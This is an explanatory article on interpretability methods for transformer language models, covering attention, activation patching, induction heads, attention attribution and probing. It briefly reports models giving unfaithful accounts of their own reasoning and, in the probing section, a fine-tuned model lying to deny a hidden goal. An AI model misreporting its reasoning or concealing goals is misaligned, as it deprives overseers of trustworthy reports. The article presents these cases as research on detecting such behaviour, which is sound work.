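# Explaining what large language models compute with attention, probes and programs

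## Transformer language models and what a faithful explanation requires

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write an answer, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until its predictions are good, rather than by writing rules for choosing tokens. The resulting procedure is encoded in the parameters, in a form nobody can read directly.

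Interpretability researchers try to recover all or part of the procedure a language model uses to get from text to prediction. Some trace which earlier words the model draws on, and some train small classifiers on its internal states. Others have the model write a program that produces the answer, or try to convert the network itself into a program. All of these approaches require an understanding of how the model makes predictions and what makes an explanation of that process correct.

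The running example is a small task. A report of an American football match mentions field goals (kicks between the posts) of 27, 21 and 25 yards. A user asks the model for the length of the shortest, and it correctly answers 21. *DROP* (2019) is a benchmark of similar questions, which require sorting, counting or arithmetic over short passages. One of its passages, reprinted in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019), has field goals of 33, 21, 53 and 24 yards and a question about the longest. Current models answer such questions easily, but how they arrive at the answers is uncertain.

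### One token's path through the network

Today's language models are based on the transformer architecture, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). For example, if the last token of the prompt is the colon after "Answer", the model has to predict "21" from that position.

The network first looks the token up in an embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each item in the vocabulary. The original transformer used vectors of 512 numbers and added a second vector to mark the token's position. The result starts the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, but lets layers pass information to one another by writing to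 it and reading from it. At this stage the colon's stream holds nothing about football, so the 21 has to come from another position, and in a standard transformer only an attention head can bring it.

Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. From every token's stream a head computes three vectors, using matrices that it learned in training. The query stands for what the current position needs, the key for what a position offers as a match, and the value for the content that the head will pass on. Stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices Q, K and V, and the head's computation is

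Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pairing of a query with a key. Softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them so that, for each query, they are positive and sum to 1. These are the attention weights. Multiplying by V then gives a weighted average of the values. Suppose that, for the colon's query, the scaled scores of "27", "21" and "25" are 0, 2 and 0, and ignore all other tokens. Softmax gives "21" a weight of about 0.79 and splits the remaining 0.21 evenly between the other two, so most of what the head gathers comes from "21".

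The division by √d is meant to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues used d = 64, so unscaled scores would typically be around 8 in size. They suspected that scores this large push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and learning stalls. Dividing by √64 = 8 brings the typical size back to about 1.

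A language model also masks later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In the report of the field goals, "21" comes before "25", so nothing at the position of "21" can depend on the 25. The vector there might record that 21 is smaller than 27, but it cannot record that 21 is the smallest of the three, so any comparison of all three has to happen at "25" or later.

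The head multiplies its weighted average by one more matrix and adds the result to the colon's stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that separate matrices determine where a head reads from and what it copies. So we can't tell from a weight of 0.79 on "21" whether the head copied the number's size, its place in the list, or just the fact that a number was there.

A feed-forward layer follows attention and processes each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a simple non-linear function and compresses the result back. It can transform information that the attention heads have moved to a position, but it cannot bring in information from other tokens. The model repeats this pair of layers many times, 96 in GPT-3. The network then multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix to produce one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A last softmax turns the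 logits into next-token probabilities.

Every component adds its output to the stream. If the final normalisation step is treated as a fixed rescaling, the logit of "21" is therefore a sum of one term for each head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the original embedding, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). These terms measure only direct contributions. A head in an early layer may add almost nothing to the logit itself and still supply the information that a later head copies into the answer.

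This picture fits current models less uniformly than it fit earlier ones. Many designs now replace some attention layers with more efficient ones, including linear attention, which compresses the preceding text into a state of fixed size. Linear-attention layers cannot retrieve past tokens individually and have no softmax weight for each token to inspect. But Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3 all keep a minority of full-attention layers, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared 11 high-performing open-weight models and found that explicit retrieval of individual tokens persists among them. An attention map of a hybrid model therefore covers only some of its layers.

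### Why did the model answer 21?

This question has three different correct answers. One lists the words the model drew on, perhaps "shortest" and the three distances. Another describes what the model represented along the way, such as the size of each number or which was the smallest so far. The third sets out the procedure that led from the report to the answer.

Knowing one of these is not enough to determine the others. Suppose the model drew on all three distances. It may have compared them, or it may have taken whichever came second in the list, a bad rule that happens to give 21 here. It may also have represented all three sizes accurately without using them. The methods in this field differ in which of these they address. Attention weights mainly provide evidence about which words the model used, probes (small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations) about what it represented,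 and executed code and recovered programs about the procedure it followed.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards for explanations that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can meet either standard without meeting the other, so it can convince every reader and still misdescribe that process.

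Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a clear example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. The researchers studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found parallel paths inside the model, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit. When they asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is valid, but it doesn't match what the researchers found inside the model.

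An explanation can also be faithful but seem implausible. If the model in the field goal example really does pick the second distance, then "It took the second number in the list" is a faithful explanation, though most readers would reject it as silly. It remains faithful even when the model is wrong. If the 21 is changed to 31, the rule gives 31, which is the wrong answer because it is now the longest of the three distances. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that evaluations of faithfulness should not use human judgement or correct answers, since both favour explanations that match what the model should have done.

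They illustrate the harm with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights carried no information about which words had mattered to the system.

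Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves out information, and a critic can always find an input on which the two differ. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs. This seems right, and it makes the choice of test important. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers can only assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

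### Why changing something beats watching it

The easiest evidence to collect is a correlation. For example, a researcher runs the model on a thousand match reports and finds an activation (one of the numbers the model computes internally) that is high whenever the shortest field goal is under 22 yards. This correlation alone does not show that the model uses the activation to answer.

But the activation may have no effect on the answer. An earlier layer may compute the smallest distance and write it to the residual stream. One component then copies it into the answer, while another raises the activation, which no later layer reads. The activation and the answer are then correlated because they share a cause. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make this point using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation,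 which ranks association below intervention and intervention below counterfactual claims about a particular case. Observation compares p(y | h), the probability of output y when internal state h occurs, with the overall probability p(y). An intervention measures p(y | do(h := h′)), the probability of y when the experimenter sets the state to h′ and lets the rest of the network run. Intervening on the unread activation would not change the answer, however strong the correlation was.

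The simplest interventions change the input. Ablation removes or blanks out something and measures the effect. For words, this means deleting them one by one. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures built on this idea. Comprehensiveness is how much the prediction changes when the supposedly important words are removed, and sufficiency is how close the prediction stays to the original when only those words remain.

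Deletion can mislead, though. In the field goal example, the right answer is still 21 if "27" is deleted, so the word looks unimportant, even for a model that compared all three numbers. If "27" is changed to "17" instead, such a model switches its answer to 17. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) add in *Explainability for Large Language Models* that deleting words one at a time ignores the correlations between them, and that models sometimes stay highly confident even when the remaining words are nonsense.

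Researchers can also intervene inside the network. They can ablate a head by setting its output to zero, adding noise to it, or replacing it with the head's average output or its output on another input. Setting the output to zero is easiest, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that this typically puts the network in a state unlike any that occurred in training. The model may then fail because the state is unusual, so its failure is weak evidence of what the head normally does.

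Activation patching partly avoids this by borrowing a value that the model itself produced on a similar prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) sets out the usual recipe, which carries over to the field goals as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt (27, 21, 25) and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt (27, 31, 25), where the right answer is 25.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, with one head's output replaced by the stored one.
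4. Measure how far the logit of "21" has risen relative to that of "25".

If the model goes back to answering 21, the patched activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests whether the activation was necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two directions are not symmetric. In Anthropic's study, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, then swapped its internal representation of Texas for that of California. The output changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is strong evidence that the model was using Texas as an intermediate step.

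*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and of corruption can change what a patching experiment appears to show. Another limit is that these experiments usually change one component at a time. If patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5, the experiment generally cannot show whether it would still do so if an earlier head had changed too, according to Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. Patching the earlier head makes the later one recompute its output, while patching the later head leaves the earlier one at its clean value. The experiment never forces the later head to a new value while the earlier one is changed, so it can miss an interaction between them.

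Kadu and colleagues then tested the missing combinations on one well-studied connection in GPT-2 small, between two kinds of head that help the model complete a sentence with the right person's name. In the median run, the later head's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size. This is reassuring about that connection in a small model from 2019, but it doesn't justify assuming the same elsewhere.

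### Predicting the model from the explanation

A different sort of test leaves the network's internals alone. If an explanation captures how a model decides, someone who reads it should be better at predicting what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a score. An observer (in practice another language model) sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts its answer to a closely related question, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

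Normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for instance, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

They tested the explanations that 18 models gave of their own answers, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when the other model was stronger, so the models' own explanations seem to contain some information that other models lack. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked about a car that would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

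This test cannot distinguish between procedures that give identical answers. The explanation "It returns the smallest number" would let an observer predict a competent model's answer on every match report, whether the model sorts the whole list, keeps a running minimum or compares the numbers in pairs. Jacovi and Goldberg trace such tests to an assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, but nothing guarantees that. Predictive success therefore supports a claim about the criteria behind a model's decisions, but showing which steps the model takes requires evidence from inside it.

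### One answer, one component, the whole model

The amount of evidence an explanation needs also depends on how much it covers. Zhao and colleagues call an account of a single prediction local, and an account of how the model works overall global. The explanation "It answered 21 because it compared the three distances" is local, and the evidence for it can come from this match report and close variations on it.

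A claim about what a component does also covers inputs that weren't tested. A head that copies the smallest distance in match reports might copy the most recent number in a recipe, so calling it a "minimum head" from match reports alone would be premature. Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction for patching, which shows that changing a head alters the output under the conditions tested, but not that the head is the mechanism or that the effect will hold on other prompts.

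Claims about the whole model are the hardest to support. A network that compares three distances directly may do something quite different with forty distances, or with distances written as words. Researchers who claim that the model finds minima by a certain procedure have to test the claim on such inputs too, including some they did not use to find the procedure.

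## The case for tracing which words the model attends to

Collecting attention weights takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes them for every token it writes. They also have a definite meaning, and few other quantities inside a transformer link so directly to the text. A weight of 0.79 on "21" is the share of one head's attention that falls on that word in the match report, and a reader can check the report to see whether the word was relevant.

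Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether raw attention weights explain a model's answers. Much of the progress since then has come from correcting the weights for what they leave out and from testing what individual attention heads do.

### Heads that track grammar

Some of the early enthusiasm came from work on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and it reads a whole passage at once, so its heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 heads of its base version. They treated each head as a classifier that needs no training. Given a word, the head predicts whichever other word gets the most attention. They then compared these predictions with the grammatical labels in annotated sentences.

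One attention head in BERT linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed rule ("pick the word two places to the left"). Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns 94.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% for a fixed rule. A third correctly linked phrases to earlier mentions of the same thing 65% of the time, close to the 69% of a small rule-based system. Nobody had taught BERT any grammar, so it must have learned these relations while training to fill in missing words.

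Clark and colleagues chose the best head for each relation, and no single head was good at syntax overall (the best scored 34.5%, against 26.3% for always choosing the next word). For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4%, barely above the 70.2% for that rule. These matches between attention and syntax are only correlations, so they don't show that BERT uses the relations.

### Induction heads

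The evidence is much better for induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied in detail. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If token B followed token A once, and A appears again, the head makes B more likely as the next token.

Suppose the match report mentions the kicker Neil Rackers, and the text later reaches "Neil" again. Treating each name as one token, the mechanism works like this:

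1. At the first "Rackers", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it and copies information about "Neil" into the residual stream of "Rackers".
2. At the second "Neil", the induction head, which sits in a later layer, computes a query that matches tokens preceded by "Neil". Because of step 1, the key of "Rackers" fits.
3. The induction head attends to "Rackers", copies its identity and raises the logit of "Rackers".

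This needs at least two layers. Before step 1, the stream of "Rackers" contains no information about what comes just before it, so no query could use that information to find "Rackers". This is why induction heads appear in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must raise that token's logit. The model can't have memorised a random sequence, so a head that meets both criteria is applying a rule that works whichever tokens appear.

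The researchers then asked whether induction heads explain in-context learning, models' tendency to predict later tokens better than earlier ones because they have more text to draw on. They measured it as the average loss (prediction error) on the 500th token minus that on the 50th. Across 34 transformers, induction heads formed early in training, when this measure suddenly improved. Changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point shifted the improvement to the same point. Ablating (disabling) the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was only correlational.

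*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the ablation to more recent models. It reports that Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on synthetic sequences when the experimenters set the output of every induction head to zero. A model with 3 billion parameters did far worse than before but stayed above chance. Zeroing heads can do damage of its own, but accuracy barely changed when the experimenters zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen other heads, so the drop probably came from losing the induction heads in particular.

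Induction heads also look simple in the weights. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters. In the paper's experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head.

### Following attention back to the input

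Induction heads also show why a single layer's attention map can mislead. By the time a later layer attends to the position of "Rackers", earlier layers have added information about "Neil" to that position. Attention to a position in a late layer can therefore draw on information about other words as well as the word at that position.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a correction called attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input words. It first allows for the residual stream, since each position keeps its old contents when a layer adds to them. If W is a layer's matrix of attention weights, averaged over its heads, and I is the identity matrix, the corrected matrix is

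A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Rollout then multiplies the corrected matrices of all the layers, from last to first. Each entry of the result is a sum over every path from one input word to one final position, with each path contributing the product of the weights along it.

In the first layer of a two-layer model, "25" might give a weight of 0.6 to "21". In the second, the colon after "Answer" might give 0.8 to "25", 0.2 to itself and none directly to "21". A map of the second layer would then show "21" at zero. Rollout halves the weights of 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.3 and 0.4 and multiplies them, so "21" gets 0.12.

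To test the method, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each input word in turn and ranked the words by how much the prediction changed. At the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with this measure, and rollout had 0.71. At the third layer, the correlation for raw attention was slightly negative, at −0.11. The improvement was far smaller for a model that classified the sentiment of sentences, where the correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance rose from 0.09 to 0.13.

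Both of those models could attend in both directions. In a model that masks later tokens, more paths lead back to the early words, so rollout gives them higher scores whether or not they matter. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this first. Rollout also assumes that every layer keeps exactly half of what a position held, and that a unit of attention always carries the same amount of information.

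### Weighing what a head carries

The assumption that a unit of attention counts equally for every token is easy to drop. Each weight multiplies a value vector, so a token with a very short vector adds little however much attention it gets. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore multiplies the weight by the length of the value vector, measured after the head's output matrix transforms it.

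Here is an example with three tokens:

| Token | Attention weight | Size of value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "21" | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| "27" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The first token gets most of the attention but contributes least. An attention map would show it as the darkest cell, even though "21" contributes almost six times as much.

In BERT, a token can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to a separator token, which marks the end of a passage and has no meaning of its own. Kobayashi and colleagues later found that the separator's value vectors tended to be smaller where its attention weights were larger (a rank correlation of −0.69), so its contribution was small. They also found that rarer words tended to have larger value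 vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the size of its vector. Frequency rank had almost no correlation with the attention weights (0.06), so anyone who looked only at the weights would have missed that BERT discounts common words.

### Attention sinks

In many current models, the first token in the prompt receives much of the attention, whatever its meaning. Such a token is called an attention sink. One reason models might need sinks is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant must still attend to something. For example, Clark and colleagues found that the head that links objects to verbs mostly attended to the separator for words that aren't nouns. They suggested that this works as a "no-op", an instruction to do nothing.

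A sink can act as a no-op only if its value vector is small. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that value vectors at the sink are typically 3 to 10 times smaller than others in the same head. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how sinks arise. A few entries in the token's residual stream grow very large, sometimes into the thousands. The normalisation before attention then rescales the whole vector, which shrinks the other entries to almost nothing. The result is nearly the same vector whatever the token was, which fits with sinks attracting attention regardless of their meaning.

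Size isn't the whole story, because value vectors also have directions and can cancel each other out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include this by measuring how far each token pushes the output in the direction it finally takes:

contribution = attention weight × (size of value vector / size of output) × cos(angle between the two)

These contributions sum to 1, and some can be negative. In the example above, suppose the vectors of "21" and "27" point the same way and the first token's vector points the opposite way. The output then has size 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.07 = 0.43. The contributions are 0.93 for "21", 0.23 for "27" and −0.16 for the first token, so by this measure the first token slightly reduces the output.

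Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. Raw attention weights were the poorest guide to which tokens mattered. Including the size of the vectors helped, and including their direction helped more.

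They left sinks out of those removals because deleting them disproportionately damages the rankings based on raw and size-weighted attention. This damage suggests that sinks do something, so they studied the sink in Llama-3.1-8B separately. As they shrank its value vector towards zero, the model's predictions got steadily worse. The sink's vector also pointed slightly against those of the other tokens, which tended to point in similar directions. They propose that many small, irrelevant attention weights add up to a drift in one direction, and that the sink cancels it.

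The common practice of deleting the first token from an attention map and rescaling the rest is risky. It may remove visual clutter, but it also removes something the model uses. Attention sinks also differ from one another. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a sink with a large value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions.

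### AT2: learning which heads to rely on

Rollout and value weighting apply the same formula to every head. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) observe that some heads are much more informative than others, and they use experiments to learn which ones to rely on. They call the method AT2, for Attribution with Attention.

The field-goal question comes from their paper and is about a passage describing a game between the Chargers and the Texans. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, answered that the shortest field goal was 21 yards, then added a sentence listing all three distances. Cohen-Wang and colleagues looked at what individual heads attended to while the model wrote that second sentence. Head 4 in layer 19 gave high weights to "27", "21" and "25". Head 22 in layer 6 and head 10 in layer 25 attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the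 passage.

This is about as clear as an attention map gets, but it isn't evidence of how the model found the smallest distance. The map covers the sentence that lists the distances. The model wrote that sentence after it had already answered 21, and could have done so by copying the distances.

AT2 gives each head one coefficient, θ, which stays the same for every prompt. The score of a source s (a token, sentence or passage in the prompt) is

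score(s) = Σ θ(ℓ,h) × Attn(ℓ,h,s)

summed over every layer ℓ and head h. Attn(ℓ,h,s) is the attention that the head gives to the source's tokens, added up over those tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response. Suppose one head gives 0.3 to "21" and another gives 0.6 to "Chargers". Plain averaging scores them 0.15 and 0.30, so the irrelevant word wins. If AT2 has learned coefficients of 1 and 0.05, the scores become 0.30 and 0.03.

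The coefficients come from ablations:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's responses to them.
2. For each prompt, make 32 ablated versions. Each one drops every token with a probability of one half, by blocking all attention to it.
3. Record how probable the original response is after each ablation.
4. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the tokens that remain correlate as strongly as possible with those probabilities (converted to log-odds).

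That takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. Scoring a new response afterwards needs no ablations at all.

#### How well the scores predict ablations

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures. The top-k drop removes the k highest-scoring sources and records how far the log-probability of the response falls:

top-k drop = log p(response | full prompt) − log p(response | prompt without the top k)

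If removing five sources cuts the probability from 0.8 to 0.1, the log-probability drops by log 8, or about 2.1. A larger drop means the method found sources the response depended on. The linear datamodeling score covers all the sources, including those ranked near the bottom. To compute it, researchers remove many random sets of sources, predict the effect of each removal by adding up the scores of the sources left in, and calculate the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities, which is 1 when the two orderings match exactly.

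They compared AT2 with three alternatives. One averages the attention of all heads. Another uses gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each token would alter the response. The third and most thorough runs between 32 and 256 new ablations for each response and fits a separate linear model to that response. AT2 beat averaging and gradients at summarising news, answering questions from documents and tracing answers back to a model's own chain of thought. It performed about as well as the per-response method did when that method used a substantial number of ablations, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did badly. Coefficients learned from a generic set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself, which suggests that a head's usefulness carries over from one kind of text to another.

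AT2 is also fast. Even when it recomputes the attention weights, it takes less than half the time of one forward pass (a single run of the model) and about an eighth of the time of the backward pass needed to compute gradients. The per-response method needs at least 32 forward passes for similar quality.

The most practical result comes from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each question requires two passages that are mixed in with irrelevant ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored the passages with AT2, kept only the highest-scoring ones and asked the model again. Its answers improved more than when the passages were scored with averaged attention or with 32 ablations per response. This is good evidence that the scores are useful beyond the measure AT2 was fitted to.

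AT2 still predicts the effect of deleting words, so it can make "27" look unimportant even when the model compared all three distances. It is a fast and fairly accurate way to find words whose removal would change a response, but it can miss other words the model used.

Researchers have since applied learning from interventions to the model's own components as well as to words. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a ranking of heads, neurons and other components by how much each is needed to preserve a behaviour. Their method leads a public benchmark for finding causally important components, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

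### Why a head attends where it does

Even a perfect score for "21" would not explain why the heads picked it out. *Progress on Attention*, a research note by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, calls this the core remaining problem. For example, when a model answers a multiple-choice question, it attends to one of the options and copies its letter. The attention weight shows which option the model chose, but not how it chose it.

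Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method for studying what determines which words a model attends to. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts where it is active. A feature might respond to first names, for example, or to correct answers.

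Before softmax, a head's score for two positions depends on the residual streams x and y at those positions through a single matrix, M, which combines the head's query and key matrices. Writing each stream as a sum of features, with activations a and b and directions f, splits the score into pairs:

xᵀMy = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ M fⱼ) + terms for biases and for whatever the dictionary misses

Each term in the attention score shows how much a pair of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position, raised or lowered the score. The researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest. They also calculate which heads carried each connection between features, so they know which heads to examine.

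One of their tests was induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The text mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The feature pairs showed that the heads favoured names in general, and names of aunts and uncles in particular. This is looser than the textbook account, in which a head attends to whatever followed "Aunt" last time. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads could match on, the model replaced "Sally" with generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads for this to work, perhaps because other heads compensate when some stop attending.

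The method also turned up a procedure the model uses to answer yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they clash. The researchers had guessed that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

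Findings like these describe the procedure behind an answer, which raw weights can't show. If a similar analysis of the field-goal question found a "shortest" feature pairing with a "small number" feature, we would learn far more about how the model reached 21 than we do from a dark cell on the word. However, the method explains each token's score separately, while a head's weight for one token also depends on the scores of all the others, so Kamath and colleagues have to look by hand for reasons why a head ignored the alternatives. In the multiple-choice case, they found that the heads matched on a "correct answer" feature, but they couldn't fully trace where it came from because the relevant inputs fell into the part that the dictionary misses.

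*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that addresses the same problem without a trained dictionary. It splits a head's query and key matrices into separate channels and lists the signal each earlier component wrote into each channel. It then removes the most influential signals until the attention weight falls below a threshold, and the removed signals are the explanation. This takes only one forward pass. Another language model described each signal in words, and the descriptions fitted better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, which is the largest of the three but still tiny by current standards.

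### Looking at a head across many texts

An attention head that does one thing on the prompts under study may do something different on other text. HeadVis, a tool that Luger, Kamath and colleagues released in May 2026, lets researchers browse a head's attention across a broad sample of text, try their own sentences and compute feature pairs for any two tokens.

Tracing attention works well on induction. In a poem with a line ending in "dream", one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The feature pairs explain this, since a feature for the "ea" sound at the end of a line matches one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would, although its matching is looser.

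Other heads are harder to label. Earlier work had identified one that helps the model keep track of the width of a line. HeadVis showed that it also links the pieces of long words and the two halves of years such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". Among years, it responds strongly only to those from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed. Another head, known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, turned out to do something broader. It seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant and is about to mention, though Luger and colleagues aren't sure that this is a single behaviour.

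A single behaviour may also be spread over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues found indirect evidence for this when they trained a simplified model of an attention layer. When they tied each of the model's features to one head, it needed two to four times as many active features to match the layer equally well. Luger and colleagues suspect the same but say there is still no confirmed example in a real language model.

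The best example of what attention maps don't show is a head that responds to things that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each naming five cities as all belonging to one country when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. But in ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, which looked senseless. The feature pairs showed that the position of "a" carried information about Zambia, which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", so that the countries matched, the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

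## The case for probing the model's activations

An attention map can show that a head attended to the word "a", but not that the vector at that position carried information about Zambia. Researchers can test for such information directly with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text, such as whether it mentions Zambia, from the model's activations alone.

The best argument for probes is that they can detect things the output doesn't state. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two fine-tuned models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one was lying, and the denials didn't reveal which, but a probe on the activations separated the two models almost perfectly.

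### Fitting a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model has worked out, by the time it starts its answer, that the shortest field goal in a match report was under 22 yards. They would proceed like this:

1. Write a few thousand match reports. Label each one 1 if its shortest field goal was under 22 yards, and 0 otherwise.
2. Run the model on every report and record the residual stream at one layer and one position, such as the colon after "Answer". The model itself stays fixed.
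3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the recorded vector, using 80% of the reports.
4. Test the classifier on the other 20%.
5. Repeat for every layer.

If the classifier is at chance in the early layers and does well from layer 12 onwards, the information has become readable by layer 12. The position matters too, because the vector at "27", the first distance in the list, can't reflect the distances after it.

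Some properties belong to a whole response rather than to one position. To probe for them, researchers may use only the last token, average the scores of all the tokens, or let the probe learn how much weight to give each one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared these options on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that the best choice depended on the behaviour and the data.

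The most common classifier is logistic regression, which turns the recorded vector x into a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of x, and b is a constant. Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. With w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5) and b = 0, the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The function σ converts this to a probability of about 0.82 that the report has the property.

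Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss over N labelled texts, where y is the label:

loss = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the report in the example has the property, it adds −log 0.82, or about 0.20, to the sum. If it doesn't, it adds −log 0.18, or about 1.70, so confident mistakes increase the sum much more. This loss is convex, so the fitting can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

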